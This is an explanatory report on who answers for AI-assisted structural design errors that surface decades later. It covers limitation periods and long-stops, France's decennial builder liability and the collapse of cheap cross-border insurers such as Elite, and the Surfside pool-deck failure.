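# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions whose harms appear decades later

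## Why harm that appears late is hard to answer for

Some decisions cause harm long after the people who made them have moved on. A flaw in a building can stay hidden for decades, and so can an illness caused by factory dust. By the time courts and legislatures have to settle who is responsible, the firms, insurers and records behind the decision may be gone. Lawyers distinguish a latent defect, a flaw that nobody could reasonably have seen when the work was accepted, from a latent injury, an injury or illness whose symptoms appear long after its cause. AI systems now help make decisions whose harms can appear this late, and the rules that will govern those harms are mostly ones that legislators wrote for buildings, workplaces and consumer goods.

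In a hypothetical case, a structural engineer in 2027 is designing an apartment block whose concrete floors rest directly on columns. She sizes one slab with an AI tool, which understates the load at some of the columns. She reviews the output, sees nothing wrong and signs the design, which makes her the engineer of record, the licensed engineer who answers for it. The contractor builds to the drawings, and the client accepts the finished building in 2028. Lawyers would call both her signature and the client's acceptance a sign-off, and many legal time limits run from one or the other. The slab is too weak around those columns, but it stands because design codes include safety margins and the heaviest loads have not yet come. The flaw may show 8, 18 or 40 years after acceptance, in 2036, 2046 or 2068.

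Existing AI tools can already produce structural designs. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that take a written brief, choose dimensions, run the structural analysis, check the result against building codes, draw it and write the report. Across 44 test cases, 56.8% of the designs met the code when the agents worked without correction, and 98.6% did when a separate physics-based checker sent each violation back for repair. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a language model replaced the physics engine in deciding which designs to accept, 58.43% of the designs it accepted broke the code.

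Even a good checker could miss the flaw in the slab, because it tests a structure against the loads it is given, and a weak slab passes if the load is too low. Luo and colleagues treat misread inputs, such as a span taken for a total length, as a typical failure of language models. Their system shows the user a preview to confirm before it computes anything, so the last safeguard against a misread input is the user noticing it.

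### What a claimant needs decades later

Suppose the flaw becomes apparent and the owners of the flats want someone to pay for repairs. They need a legal duty that is still in force, someone able to pay, surviving evidence, and a causal link they can prove. Each of these can be lost separately as time passes, and the claim fails if any one is missing.

The duty may or may not depend on fault. Under fault liability, the owners must show that the defendant was careless, for example that a competent engineer in 2027 would have noticed the low load. Strict liability removes that requirement. Someone scalded by a bursting kettle need only prove that the kettle was defective and that it scalded her, however careful the factory was. The difference between the two grows as harm takes longer to appear, because proving fault in 2046 means establishing what careful practice was in 2027, and engineers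 are still working out how to use these tools carefully.

Both kinds of duty expire. A limitation period is the time allowed for suing, usually counted from the damage or its discovery. Under a three-year limit, a driver hurt in a collision in March 2027 must sue by March 2030. A long-stop is a final cut-off that runs from a fixed event, whether or not anyone could have known of the harm. If a 15-year long-stop runs from a negligent design in 2027, an owner whose wall first cracks in 2043 has no claim. Americans call long-stops statutes of repose. According to Justia's summary of the US Supreme Court ruling in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), a statute of limitations begins to run when the claim accrues, and a statute of repose begins to run from the defendant's last culpable act or omission.

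The two time limits often apply together. According to CMS's *A review of the recent Law Commission Report on limitation of actions*, English law on latent damage gives the claimant six years from the damage or three years from learning of it, whichever ends later, but never more than 15 years from the mistake (the long-stop). Suppose a designer's mistake in 2027 causes hidden damage in 2030. An owner who finds the damage in 2035 has until 2038 to claim. An owner who finds it in 2041 has only until 2042, because of the long-stop.

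The claimant also needs a defendant who can pay. By 2046 the engineer's firm may have closed, and the contractor may have been a company that its owners set up for one project. Such defendants are judgment-proof, Shavell's (1986) term in *The Judgment Proof Problem* for parties who cannot pay in full what a court finds they owe. Joint and several liability is one partial remedy. It lets the claimant collect the whole loss from any one of the parties that caused it. If an engineer and a builder together owe 1 million dollars and the builder is bankrupt, the engineer owes the whole million. This protects claimants as long as one defendant remains solvent, but that defendant must cover the others' shares.

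The vendor of the AI software may well outlast the engineer and still owe very little. The law firm Bracewell (2026) warns builders that a vendor's standard terms may limit its liability to the subscription fees and disclaim any warranty that the system is fit for safety-critical construction. Those terms do not bind the flat owners, who never signed anything, but they do bind the engineer who accepted them, so she may be able to pass almost none of the bill on to the vendor.

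Insurance cover also depends on dates. An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy period, whenever the claim arrives. If a leak ruins a ceiling in 2030 and the owner sues in 2034, the 2030 policy pays. A claims-made policy pays only for claims that arrive while it is in force, so the same suit would fall on the 2034 policy, and if the builder had stopped buying cover in 2033, no insurer would pay. Engineers usually buy claims-made cover for professional mistakes, a form that insurers favoured partly because of claims like those over asbestos. An engineer who retires therefore needs run-off cover, which insures against claims made after work stops. An occurrence policy from 2027 would probably not help with the slab either, since the damage happens in 2046. Insurers dislike long-tail risks, whose claims arrive many years after the premium, because they have to set the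 price long before they learn the cost.

The surviving evidence would have to include the calculations, the version of the tool, what the engineer typed in and what she checked. Bracewell notes that after an accident with automated equipment, the most useful records may be in logs and update histories that the vendor controls and may not keep. A lawyer can demand those records the day after an accident on site, but with a latent defect nobody knows for 18 years that there is anything to demand. It may not even be clear that AI was involved. According to NCSEA's *Structural engineering report explores the future of AI adoption workforce and teams*, a summary of research by the US council of structural engineers' associations, firms commonly rely on AI inside the software they already use, and a set of drawings need not record which software feature did the sizing.

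The first question about causation is whether the failure came from the low load figure or from corrosion, poor concrete, a heavy roof garden or forty years of neglect. The second is whether the tool got the figure wrong or the engineer entered a wrong dimension. That hardly matters in a suit against the engineer, because she signed, but it may decide a suit against the vendor. By 2046 the vendor may have retired the model, so that no expert can run it again.

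### The case for a final cut-off, and the case against

Long-stops arose from a problem with the traditional rule, which started the limitation period when the damage happened, whether or not anyone knew about it. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Report on the Ultimate Limitation Period* (1990) describes the English case that discredited this rule, *Cartledge v E Jopling & Sons*. Workers in a badly ventilated factory had contracted pneumoconiosis, a lung disease with no early symptoms. The factory had fixed the ventilation by 1950, and the men sued in 1956, after the disease came to light. The courts held that six years had already passed since the damage, so their claims had expired before they knew they were ill.

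Reformers responded by starting the time limit only when the claimant could have known of the harm. Because that might never happen, they also added a long-stop, a final cut-off that applies whether or not the claimant knows. British Columbia adopted both in 1975, with a general cut-off of 30 years that the Commission had proposed partly to leave room for industrial disease. Oregon went through the same sequence faster. In 1966 its highest court held that a patient's time to sue over an object left in the body ran from its discovery, and the legislature responded with a cut-off. In a later opinion, available on vLex, the court recalls applying that cut-off to architects and engineers over a roof that collapsed some 17 years later, and accepting that the cut-off could abolish a claim before it arose.

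Defenders of long-stops first cite lost evidence. Witnesses die and papers disappear, which hurts both sides, but the British Columbia commission thought defendants suffer more because they may not know that a claim is coming and so have no reason to keep records, especially when the mistake was one routine act among many. An engineering firm that sizes hundreds of slabs a year is in this position. The commission also worried that the later the trial, the more likely a court is to judge old conduct by new standards. This worry has some force for AI tools, because errors in 2027 software that a careful engineer had never heard of at the time may be common knowledge by 2046.

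The other reasons for an end date are financial. A possible lawsuit is a liability of unknown size, which makes it harder for a firm to borrow and plan. An end date lets the firm close its accounts and makes the risk easier to insure. *Limitation of Actions* (2001), a review by the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, argued that defendants are entitled to some limit on their need for insurance. It proposed a ten-year long-stop, or final deadline, for most claims. More than 85% of those who responded on claims other than personal injury supported the idea of a cut-off.

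More than a century ago, Oliver Wendell Holmes called taking away someone's rights because time has passed "a pure evil as far as it goes" and asked what justified it, a question with which Ochoa and Wistrich (1997) open their study of time limits. An ordinary limitation period has a reasonable justification, which is that the claimant knew and did nothing. That does not justify a long-stop, which also bars claims by people who did not know they had one. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014) describes a company that sold land in 1987 with a promise that it was environmentally sound. In 2009, later owners learned that chemicals stored there had contaminated their well water. The Supreme Court held that the federal clean-up statute did not displace state statutes of repose.

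The Law Commission first suggested a 30-year long-stop, or final cut-off, for personal injury claims, but about 55% of those who responded rejected any such limit. Doctors told it that mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, takes between 15 and 60 years to appear, with a median above 30, so the proposed cut-off would have barred most victims' claims. A cut-off long enough for nearly all of them would have been too long to help defendants. The commission therefore recommended no long-stop for personal injury and kept the ten-year limit for other losses. The Law Commission records that the government accepted the scheme in principle in 2002 and dropped it in 2009.

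Britain is reconsidering the rule that claims over defective products expire ten years after supply. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, argues for 25 years, at least for latent personal injury. It responds to the worry about stale evidence by arguing that digital batch tracking and duties to retain records make old claims easier to try than they used to be, and that British courts already hear injury claims of long latency. This seems right for a car part with a serial number. It is much less convincing for an AI tool whose logs belong to a vendor with no duty to keep them, unless someone first imposes that duty. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products. Its terms of reference, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory and compliance*,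 include whether to extend the ten-year limit for latent harm and how the limit should work for software.

Defenders of the long-stop tend to overlook that it shifts the loss to whoever owns the flat when the slab cracks, perhaps a family that bought it the year before. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on who could have prepared for the loss more cheaply. The engineer and the vendor could at least have priced it in 2027. The family could have commissioned a survey, but surveyors do not usually recalculate the load on a column.

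### What delay does to care

Liability is meant both to compensate for harm and to make people careful beforehand, because they expect to pay for their mistakes. A long delay before harm appears weakens that expectation.

Suppose a mistake made today will cost the firm an amount D if it comes to light t years from now. The firm pays only if it still exists. If its chance of surviving any given year is s, its chance of surviving t years is s^t. Money due later also counts for less than money due now, and with a yearly discount rate r, a payment t years away is worth 1/(1+r)^t of its face value. So the cost that the firm weighs today is

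D × s^t / (1+r)^t

With s = 0.95 and r = 10%, the weight on D is about 23% at 10 years and 1.2% at 30 years. These inputs are illustrative. No survey of engineering firms lies behind them, and the result is sensitive to both:

| Yearly survival and discount rate | 8 years | 10 years | 18 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.95, r = 10% | 31% | 23% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
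| s = 0.99, r = 10% | 43% | 35% | 15% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| s = 0.95, r = 3% | 52% | 45% | 23% | 8.8% | 3.9% |
| s = 0.99, r = 3% | 73% | 67% | 49% | 30% | 21% |

A firm that is likely to survive and discounts the future lightly gives a cost 30 years away almost a third of the weight it would give the same cost today. A firm that is likely to fail and has a high cost of capital gives it about an eightieth. For any firm that could fail or that discounts future costs, the weight falls the later the cost arrives.

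The discounting in the formula is reasonable in itself, since money later is worth less to the victims too, though perhaps not 10% a year less. The survival term is harder to defend, because the harm can still occur after the firm has closed. Suppose an independent check of the slab costs 10,000 dollars and lowers the chance of a 20-million-dollar failure in year 30 by one percentage point. On average, it saves 200,000 dollars in that year. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth about 11,500 dollars today, so a firm certain to survive would buy the check. A firm with a 95% chance of surviving each year would value the saving at only about 2,500 dollars and skip the check. If the failure were due in year 10, the same firm would value the saving at about 46,000 dollars and buy the check.

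Limited assets make this worse. Shavell (2005) shows that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often. In the formula, D cannot exceed what the firm and its insurance could pay. If they could pay only 2 million dollars of a 20-million-dollar loss, the 2,500 falls to about 250.

A long-stop sets the weight to zero for every year after the cut-off. For harm at 18 years, this removes a weight of 7.1% (first row of the table), but for harm at 40 years it removes only 0.3%. The argument that long-stops encourage carelessness is therefore weaker than it first looks for very late harm, which small firms had little reason to worry about anyway. For the same reason, abolishing the long-stop would help the victims of a surviving firm more than it would make anyone more careful in 2027.

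The engineer also decides, not just the firm, and she has reasons besides lawsuits to take care. She has a licence and a reputation, and presumably does not want to hurt anyone. But delay weakens these motives too. If she is 45 when she signs, she is 54 when the slab fails in the earliest version of the story and 86 in the last. Delay also cuts off learning. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, argues that engineers build up judgment only while they stay in contact with the long-run consequences of their decisions, and that splitting the work into tasks for software weakens this contact. In his example, which predates AI, researchers worked out practical ways to make houses more resistant to wind after a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, but American builders still put up neighbourhoods with much the same weaknesses.

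If an insurer charges for cover in the later years on the day of sign-off, the firm pays for that risk in 2027, whether or not it still exists in 2046. An insurer that asks how the slab was checked also has a reason to charge less if the check was independent. This works only if the insurer still exists when the claim arrives.

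## France's ten-year builder liability and the insurers that failed

Since 1978, France's Spinetta law has made everyone who designs or constructs a building liable for serious defects for ten years after the client accepts the work, whether or not they were careless. They must insure this decennial liability, and the client must buy a second policy that pays for repairs before anyone has worked out who was at fault. Builders and clients pay the premiums around the time work starts, so the protection depends on the insurer still being in business when a claim arrives. From 2016 on, several insurers that had sold this cover cheaply in France failed.

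### Who is liable, and for what damage

Article 1792-1 of the Civil Code, which the law-firm website French Business Law gives in English, defines a builder broadly. The definition covers architects, contractors and technicians who have a contract with the owner for the work, and anyone who sells a finished building that he built or had built, such as a developer. A subcontractor is not a builder in this sense because his contract is with the contractor, but suits against him over the same damage also lapse ten years after acceptance. A manufacturer shares the contractor's liability if it made a component to meet precise requirements fixed in advance and the contractor installed it as instructed. These articles do not mention software, and a vendor that sold its AI tool to the engineer is probably not a builder because it has no contract with the owner.

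Article 1792 covers only serious damage, meaning damage that compromises the solidity of the work or makes it unfit for its purpose, even when the ground was the cause. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, a wall that falls down qualifies, but cracked or discoloured plaster does not. Fitness for purpose is the wider test, because a roof that lets in rain may still be solid. French courts have also interpreted "work" broadly, including retaining walls and tennis courts.

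An owner who meets this test does not have to prove carelessness, so it does not matter what a careful engineer would have checked in 2027. The builder avoids liability only by showing an external cause. Article 1792-5 voids any clause that excludes or limits this liability. An engineer therefore cannot limit her liability to the owners, even though a vendor of AI software can limit its liability to her.

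The ten years run from acceptance, the act by which the client takes over the work, with or without reservations about visible defects. Decennial liability covers only hidden defects, so a client who accepts an obvious fault without comment loses this protection for it. Often nobody signs anything, and the courts infer acceptance from payment or from the client moving in. Squire Patton Boggs notes that this allows insurers to contest their cover. During the first year the contractor must also fix any defect the client reports, serious or not.

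Article 1792-4-1 discharges the builder when the ten years end, and Article 1792-4-3 bars most other suits against builders and subcontractors at the same time. Except in cases of fraud, the period therefore also works as a long-stop. If the client accepted a block of flats in 2028, the owners must pay to repair a slab that first cracks in 2039.

Damage that owners report in time but that becomes serious later is harder to classify. CMS's *Future defects may be covered by the builders' decennial warranty* (2017) describes the leading example. Two people hired a contractor in January 2008 to raise and re-roof their house, and acceptance dated from that July. They soon noticed defects, and in February 2010 a court-appointed expert reported wide cracks across all the façades. He found the house solid and dry for the moment, but said the cracks would certainly get worse within the ten years and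 let water in. The appeal court in Rennes rejected the claim because the house was still fit to live in. In May 2017 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that decision, in line with its rulings since 2002. A builder is already liable if the damage will certainly become serious enough before the ten years are up.

The rule applies only if the expert can say that the damage will become serious by a particular date. The owner cannot claim under it for a crack that appears in year nine and that the expert expects to become dangerous in year fifteen. French courts treat "evolving" damage separately. If the owner reported serious damage in time and it spreads after year ten from the same cause, the owner can generally claim for the spread as well.

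### Repairs first, blame afterwards

Strict liability still leaves an owner with a leaking building and several firms blaming one another. The owner's insurance policy, *dommages-ouvrage*, deals with this. French Business Law's *Article L242-1 of the French Insurance Code* requires anyone who has building work done to buy the policy before work starts on site, for himself and for later owners. Public bodies and large companies are exempt when they build something other than housing. The policy covers the same kinds of damage as decennial liability. Cover normally begins when the contractor's one-year guarantee expires, and it ends ten years after acceptance. According to the trade magazine Building, the client pays the premium at the outset so that the policy continues even if the client later goes into liquidation.

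Take a block of flats that the client accepted in June 2020 and whose floors begin to sag in early 2026. The floors are common property, so it falls to the building manager to file the claim. For damage inside one flat the co-owner would file, and tell the manager, according to a leaflet from the construction-quality agency AQC (2024). If a complete claim reaches the insurer on 2 March, the deadlines are these:

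| Days after receipt | Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 March | Last day for the insurer to object that information is missing |
| 60 | 1 May | Insurer accepts or refuses cover, giving reasons if it refuses |
| 90 | 31 May | Insurer offers a sum for the repairs |
| 105 | 15 June | Insurer pays, if the owners accepted the offer on 31 May |

The insurer appoints an expert, who inspects the building during these weeks. The compulsory policy wording, in French Business Law's *Article Annexe II art A243-1 of the French Insurance Code*, limits the expert to finding out what is strictly needed to stop the damage getting worse and to repair it. The expert writes a preliminary report, which the insurer uses to decide on cover, and then a second report on the repairs and their cost. The insurer can commission a further report on who caused the damage, but the owners do not have to wait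 for it. For losses under 1,800 euros, the insurer may choose not to appoint an expert.

An insurer that misses the 60-day limit can no longer refuse cover once the owners notify it. If it misses either limit or makes an obviously inadequate offer, the owners may start the repairs, and the insurer owes interest at twice the legal rate on top of the compensation. Owners who dispute the amount but want to start repairs can demand an advance of at least three-quarters of the offer, which the insurer must pay within 15 days. In an unusually large or difficult case, the insurer may ask for up to 135 extra days to prepare its offer, but only on technical grounds and with the owners' consent.

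Once the insurer has paid, it takes over the owners' rights and claims the money back from the builders and their liability insurers, according to each one's share of responsibility. In the Assemblée nationale's *assurance construction*, a parliamentary question about this insurance, the government's reply of January 2007 describes the owner's policy as a way of financing repairs quickly, before any search for responsibility. The expert must consult the builders and their insurers from the beginning, before he files each report, so they will find it harder to claim later that the damage was something else.

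The builders' own cover also continues if they go out of business. On large sites, builders may share a collective policy on top of their individual ones. French Business Law's *Article Annexe III art A243-1 of the French Insurance Code* sets out the compulsory wording of this policy. The insurer must maintain cover for the whole period of liability with no further premium. A builder who inexcusably ignores the accepted rules of the trade forfeits his cover, but the insurer cannot refuse to pay the people entitled to the money on that ground. An engineer who signed an AI tool's output without any check might conceivably lose her cover this way. She would then be answerable to the insurer, but the owners would still get their repairs.

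The owner's policy also helps preserve evidence. The client must send the insurer plans and descriptions of all the work as carried out within a month of completion, and the signed record of acceptance, with any doubts the inspector still had, within a month of acceptance. The client must also be able to show that the contractors had liability cover. The insurer, which is outside the project, therefore holds a file from the start, but the file need not contain the structural calculations or any record of how the engineer used an AI tool.

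None of this is very expensive for the client. In an old, undated article, *Building* put the owner's policy, which the client pays for once, at about 1.5% of the cost of the works, or 150,000 euros on a 10-million-euro block. The builders' liability premiums and the inspector's fee are extra. Prices have probably risen since. *Le marché de l'assurance construction* (2023), by the broker Satec, reported rising rates for both kinds of cover, more claims over the previous ten years, and insurers withdrawing from housing developments. Established insurers still do a lot of this business. SMABTP's *Chiffres clés 2025* (2026) puts the builders' mutual's turnover at 3,076 million euros, up 13.2% in a year, with construction cover making up 29%.

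The system has gaps even when no insurer fails. Since 2005 the duty to insure has not applied to bridges, roads, ports, airports or industrial installations, although their builders are still liable for ten years. Where insurance is compulsory, failing to buy it can bring six months in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros, yet Squire Patton Boggs reports anecdotal evidence that builders and owners without cover are not uncommon.

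### The technical inspector

An insurer that collects its whole premium before the foundations are laid has a strong interest in what happens on site. It relies largely on the *contrôleur technique*, a licensed inspector whom the client hires to examine the design studies and the construction work. The inspector may not design or build anything. The law requires an inspector for some buildings, such as high-rises. According to *Building*, insurers often insist on one for other buildings because it lowers the risk and therefore the premium.

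Under the compulsory policy wording, the client must send all the inspector's opinions and reservations to the insurer and the builder concerned at the same time, and may not stop the insurer from asking the inspector for more. The inspector also has money at stake because he carries ten-year liability himself, and the client must be able to prove that the inspector has insured it.

This comes close to the independent check that a firm with doubtful prospects would skip. In France the client pays for the check, and an insurer that expects to be around for ten years has a reason to demand it. If an AI tool sized a slab for too low a load, the inspector could catch the error only if he worked out the load from the architect's drawings instead of accepting the one he was given, as an automated checker does. No one in this arrangement has a financial reason to look for a flaw that will first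 appear in year 20.

### Belgium's narrower version

Belgium had ten-year liability for builders long before a law of 31 May 2017 required them to insure it. Part of a recent issue of the law journal RJI (2026) covers who must insure, the financial limits and the exceptions. The duty applies to contractors, architects and other providers of construction services, including engineers, but only for work on housing. It is also limited to the solidity, stability and watertightness of the structure, whereas the French rule extends to anything that makes a building unfit for use. An insurer may cap its cover at 500,000 euros per claim when the building would cost more than that to rebuild, which would cover little of the cost of a structural fault in a large block of flats.

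Belgium's system does not include an owner's policy. Owners there have to establish that the builder is liable before his insurer pays, and experts can dispute this for years while the building deteriorates. Clients do save the price of one policy, and France found that an owner's policy protects the owner only if the insurer can pay.

### Cheap cover from abroad

Ten-year cover is hard to price. ACPR, France's insurance supervisor, notes in *Some statistics concerning French Construction Insurance Market* that insurers must invest a premium they receive when the site opens and then manage claims over very long periods, which makes it hard for a newcomer to compile reliable statistics. An insurer that charges too little may not find out for years, and it looks prosperous in the meantime.

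A simplified example shows how long this can last. An insurer sells a batch of policies each year for five years. Each batch will eventually cost 100 million euros in claims, spread evenly over the ten years after the sale, but the insurer charges only 70 million for it. Leaving interest and expenses aside, its cash grows every year:

| End of year | Premiums so far | Claims paid so far | Cash held | Claims still to come |
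|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70m | 0 | 70m | 100m |
| 3 | 210m | 30m | 180m | 270m |
| 5 | 350m | 100m | 250m | 400m |

If it then stops selling, it can keep paying claims in full for another five years, until the money runs out at the end of year 10 with 150 million euros of claims still to come. Honest accounts would show the shortfall from the first year, since the insurer must set aside reserves for future claims. But the reserves depend on an estimate of those claims, which a newcomer is likely to get wrong. A manager who doubts that the company will exist in year 10 also has little reason to correct the estimate, which is the same incentive problem the engineering firm has.

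Insurers from other European states began selling construction cover in France in the late 2000s. The government later told parliament that a number of them had failed, mostly between 2010 and 2018, after pursuing aggressive growth by charging well below market prices, selecting risks loosely and paying intermediaries high commissions (Assemblée nationale, *Libre prestation de service*). In a published question, one deputy cited an estimate from people in the trade that such low-cost insurers had about 500,000 contracts in France, including both owners' and builders' policies (Assemblée nationale, *Crise du secteur de l'assurance-construction*).

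France made the insurance compulsory, but its supervisor could do little about these insurers' finances. Under European rules, an insurer licensed in one state of the European Economic Area may sell in all the others, and the authority that licensed it checks its solvency. A minister explained this in 2021 in the Assemblée nationale's *Problématiques des défaillances d'assureurs intervenant sur le marché français*, replying to a deputy who had complained that the home states' rules were less strict than France's. Whether or not they were, the home supervisor was overseeing an insurer of buildings in another country, under a compulsory insurance system that its own country might not have.

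The failures then came close together. In *Défaillance des assureurs construction en LPS*, Verspieren, a broker, records that Gable, a Liechtenstein company, lost the right to write new business in France on 9 September 2016, that a Danish court put Alpha into liquidation on 8 May 2018, and that another Danish insurer, Qudos, followed at the end of November 2018. The ACPR counted five insurers from elsewhere in the European Economic Area that had to stop trading within 24 months, four of which sold owners' policies. Two of them, Alpha and Elite, depended on CBL, a New Zealand group that backed Alpha and was Elite's main reinsurer, meaning that it insured part of Elite's own risk, so a client who chose Elite over Alpha for safety would have gained very little.

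Owners tended to learn that an insurer had failed when they needed to make a claim. One deputy told the Assemblée nationale about a recurring pattern in which people who had bought flats before they were built found serious faults, turned to the building's insurer, and discovered that it no longer existed.

### Elite and its creditors

Elite's collapse is the best documented, because its administrators, the insolvency specialists who run a failed company, came from the accounting firm PwC, which publishes their papers. Elite was licensed in Gibraltar and sold many kinds of cover across Europe. In France it sold both halves of the Spinetta system, according to PwC's letter to French customers, *Lettre de déclaration de pratique* (2026). Elite could therefore insure both the owner of a building and the roofer who worked on it.

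According to PwC's *Explanatory Statement*, Elite stopped issuing policies in July 2017 while it was still solvent, and new investors bought it in January 2018. CBL became insolvent soon afterwards, which helped push Elite below its minimum capital. An actuarial review in 2019 led the directors to conclude that Elite could not meet its liabilities, and it entered administration on 11 December 2019. The directors put its liabilities at £315 million and its assets at £245 million, enough to cover about 78 pence in the pound before insolvency costs. The administrators did not audit these figures. Elite then had nearly a million direct policyholders, and some of its policies ran until at least 2035.

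The administrators could not safely share out the money while new claims on these long policies might keep arriving for another 15 years. Gibraltar's insolvency law lets administrators end, or "disclaim", contracts that are a burden on the company. They used it to terminate every French construction policy from 15 September 2020. An owner whose building dated from the summer of 2017 received a little over three of the ten years of cover they had bought.

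Owners could still claim damages for the loss of the policy, but from an insolvent insurer they could recover only a share of whatever was left. They also had to limit their loss, for example by buying replacement cover, which meant paying a second time to insure the remaining years. If an insurer refuses to provide this compulsory cover, a public body, the Bureau central de tarification, can set the premium at which it must do so.

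Elite's administrators described its records as poor and incomplete when they asked the court how to notify people. The company had compiled most of its lists of names before 2017, and its construction policies attach to the building, so the named policyholder may since have sold the building or died. PwC's question-and-answer document *Elite Insurance Company Limited (in Adminstration)* (2026) warns that present owners may have rights under a policy that a developer or previous owner took out. Many of these owners presumably don't know this.

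To close the estate, Elite's administrators proposed a scheme of arrangement, a settlement that binds all of a company's creditors once enough of them vote for it and a court approves. Creditors voted on 7 May 2026. PwC's *Notice of the Result of the Scheme Meetings* (2026) reports unanimous support among the creditors who took part in the class that included the French owners. Gibraltar's Supreme Court approved the scheme on 27 May, and it took effect on 4 June. Under PwC's *Notice of Scheme Effective Date* (2026), creditors in that class had until 1 December 2026 to submit a claim, and anyone who missed the date has no further rights against Elite. All valid claims will be paid at the same percentage, which the administrators have not announced. They expected to pay in early 2027.

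A scheme like this is sensible for the creditors as a group, who would otherwise wait years for a smaller payment, but it disadvantages owners whose buildings have latent defects. Although the scheme allows claims for possible future losses, an owner who sees nothing wrong has little reason to file one and little evidence to support it. The deadline therefore acts as another long-stop, and it fell before the French ten-year period ended.

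Some builders who had moved to Elite also could not fall back on their previous insurer. The Cour de cassation (2022) ruled on the case of a roofing contractor that took on a job in May 2013 while insured by Axa and switched to Elite in January 2014. Part of its professional liability cover was on a claims-made basis, with run-off cover from Axa for later claims. The court held that buying the same claims-made cover from a second insurer irrevocably ends the first insurer's run-off cover. Compulsory decennial cover is safer in this respect because it stays with the insurer that covered the job when work began, even if the builder later switches.

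### The guarantee fund, and who stayed uncovered

France's Fonds de garantie des assurances obligatoires de dommages protects customers when the insurer behind certain compulsory policies fails. Before 2018 it did not cover customers of foreign insurers operating across borders. A reform extended it to owners' policies for buildings in France, wherever the insurer was based, but only if the policies were taken out or renewed from 1 July 2018. Gable and Elite had already stopped selling in France by then, so the reform left out most customers of the insurers whose failures had prompted it. In April 2019 the government advised those customers to buy new cover for the rest of their ten years.

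Parliament corrected this in the finance law for 2022, which extended the fund to every owner's policy still in force on 1 July 2018, including those whose cover began as early as 2 July 2008. The government then overstated the fund's reach by saying that it covered all the failures of cross-border insurers. The fund pays only for damage that arises before the policy ends, and Elite's administrators had ended its policies before the law changed.

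| Position of an owner after Elite's failure | What the fund pays |
|---|---|
| Elite owner's policy in force on 1 July 2018, damage before 15 September 2020 | 90% of an eligible claim |
| The same policy, damage after that date | Nothing |
| Elite owner's policy that had expired before 1 July 2018 | Nothing |
| No owner's policy, and a builder with liability cover from Elite | Nothing |
| Lost rent and similar losses | Nothing |

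The situation in the fourth row may well be the hardest on ordinary households. Someone who hires a local tradesman to build an extension often skips the owner's policy and relies on the tradesman's liability cover, which the fund has never protected. If that insurer fails, the tradesman is still liable for the rest of the ten years, but neither an insurer nor the fund will pay on his behalf, and a small building firm is very unlikely to be able to pay for a large structural repair itself.

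Even owners in the first row have had trouble collecting. The fund does not handle individual files and pays only when the liquidator or administrator asks it to. In 2023 the government acknowledged, in the Assemblée nationale's *Faillites de compagnies d'assurance et indemnisation des assurés*, that this causes delays when the insolvency is abroad. By December 2025 the fund had paid 789,000 euros on 46 Elite claims, about 17,000 euros each, and none of it in the preceding six months, according to PwC's *Joint Administrators' progress report* (2026). About 9,800 claims of all kinds, most of them dormant, were still open across Elite's European business, with an estimated value of 107 million pounds. Some of the unpaid French claims may still be eligible, because some owners lacked the expert's report that the fund requires and the administrators were still trying to arrange one for them.

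An owner whose block the client accepted in July 2017 with an Elite policy might see her floor start to sag in January 2027. The damage falls within the ten-year liability period, so the policy should have paid for the repair within months. But the policy ended in 2020, which means the fund owes her nothing, and the creditors' scheme closed to new claims in December 2026. She can still sue the builder until July 2027, but whether she recovers anything depends on whether he is still trading and which insurer he chose.

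## Surfside: a forty-year-old design flaw under American repose laws

A building can hide a fault for much longer than the ten years French builders are liable for. Champlain Towers South, a seafront block of 136 flats in Surfside, Florida, dated from 1981. On 24 June 2021 two of its three parts collapsed, killing 98 people. The original design was far too weak in places, but the deadline for suing the designers had passed about 25 years before the collapse. The survivors and victims' families still received more than a billion dollars, none of it from the firms that designed and built the block.

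### Why the pool deck failed

NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, spent almost five years looking for the cause of the collapse. It weighed two dozen possible starting points and settled on the pool deck, a street-level concrete slab above the garage. The deck rested directly on columns, like the floors in the hypothetical block that the engineer signs off in 2027. A slab supported this way can fail by punching shear, in which it bends down around a column and diagonal cracks open in the concrete. Once a crack is wide enough, the joint loses most of its strength and the slab can drop as though the column had punched a hole in it.

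The first joint most likely failed about three weeks before the collapse, and the joint at the next column about two weeks later. The slab around them probably sagged an inch or two but stayed up, because neighbouring columns took over the load. People noticed odd things, but nobody seems to have understood what they meant. A gate on the deck jammed because one side had sunk less than half an inch, and it jammed again a week before the collapse after sinking about an inch. Leaks in the garage ceiling dried up, and the water began to run down a single column instead.

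On 24 June the failure spread from joint to joint until the deck fell into the garage. As it fell, it tore concrete out of two joints at the foot of the tower, each holding up 13 storeys. When investigators loaded a replica of one of these joints with 650,000 pounds and then broke the deck away from it, the steel in the column buckled. The tower came down several minutes after the deck.

The agency hired a structural design firm to check the original drawings against the codes of 1981 and of today. The deck as designed fell short of both in many places, and in some it had less than half the strength that the code required. The contractor then built the deck weaker than the drawings specified. Steel bars near the top of a slab resist its bending over the columns, and they work best close to the surface. The drawings placed them under three-quarters of an inch of concrete, but investigators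 generally found them under about two inches. Near the columns the bars were 20% to 40% farther apart than specified, and over one column only two bars passed in each direction instead of four. No available record shows whether the design engineer approved these changes or whether an inspector saw them.

Later owners and builders added weight. The deck held large planters that the drawings did not show, and palm trees grew in them for much of the building's life. During a major repair about 15 years after construction, the owners' association had new pavers laid on a bed of sand over a slab that was already too weak. Salty water leaked through cracks and corroded some of the steel.

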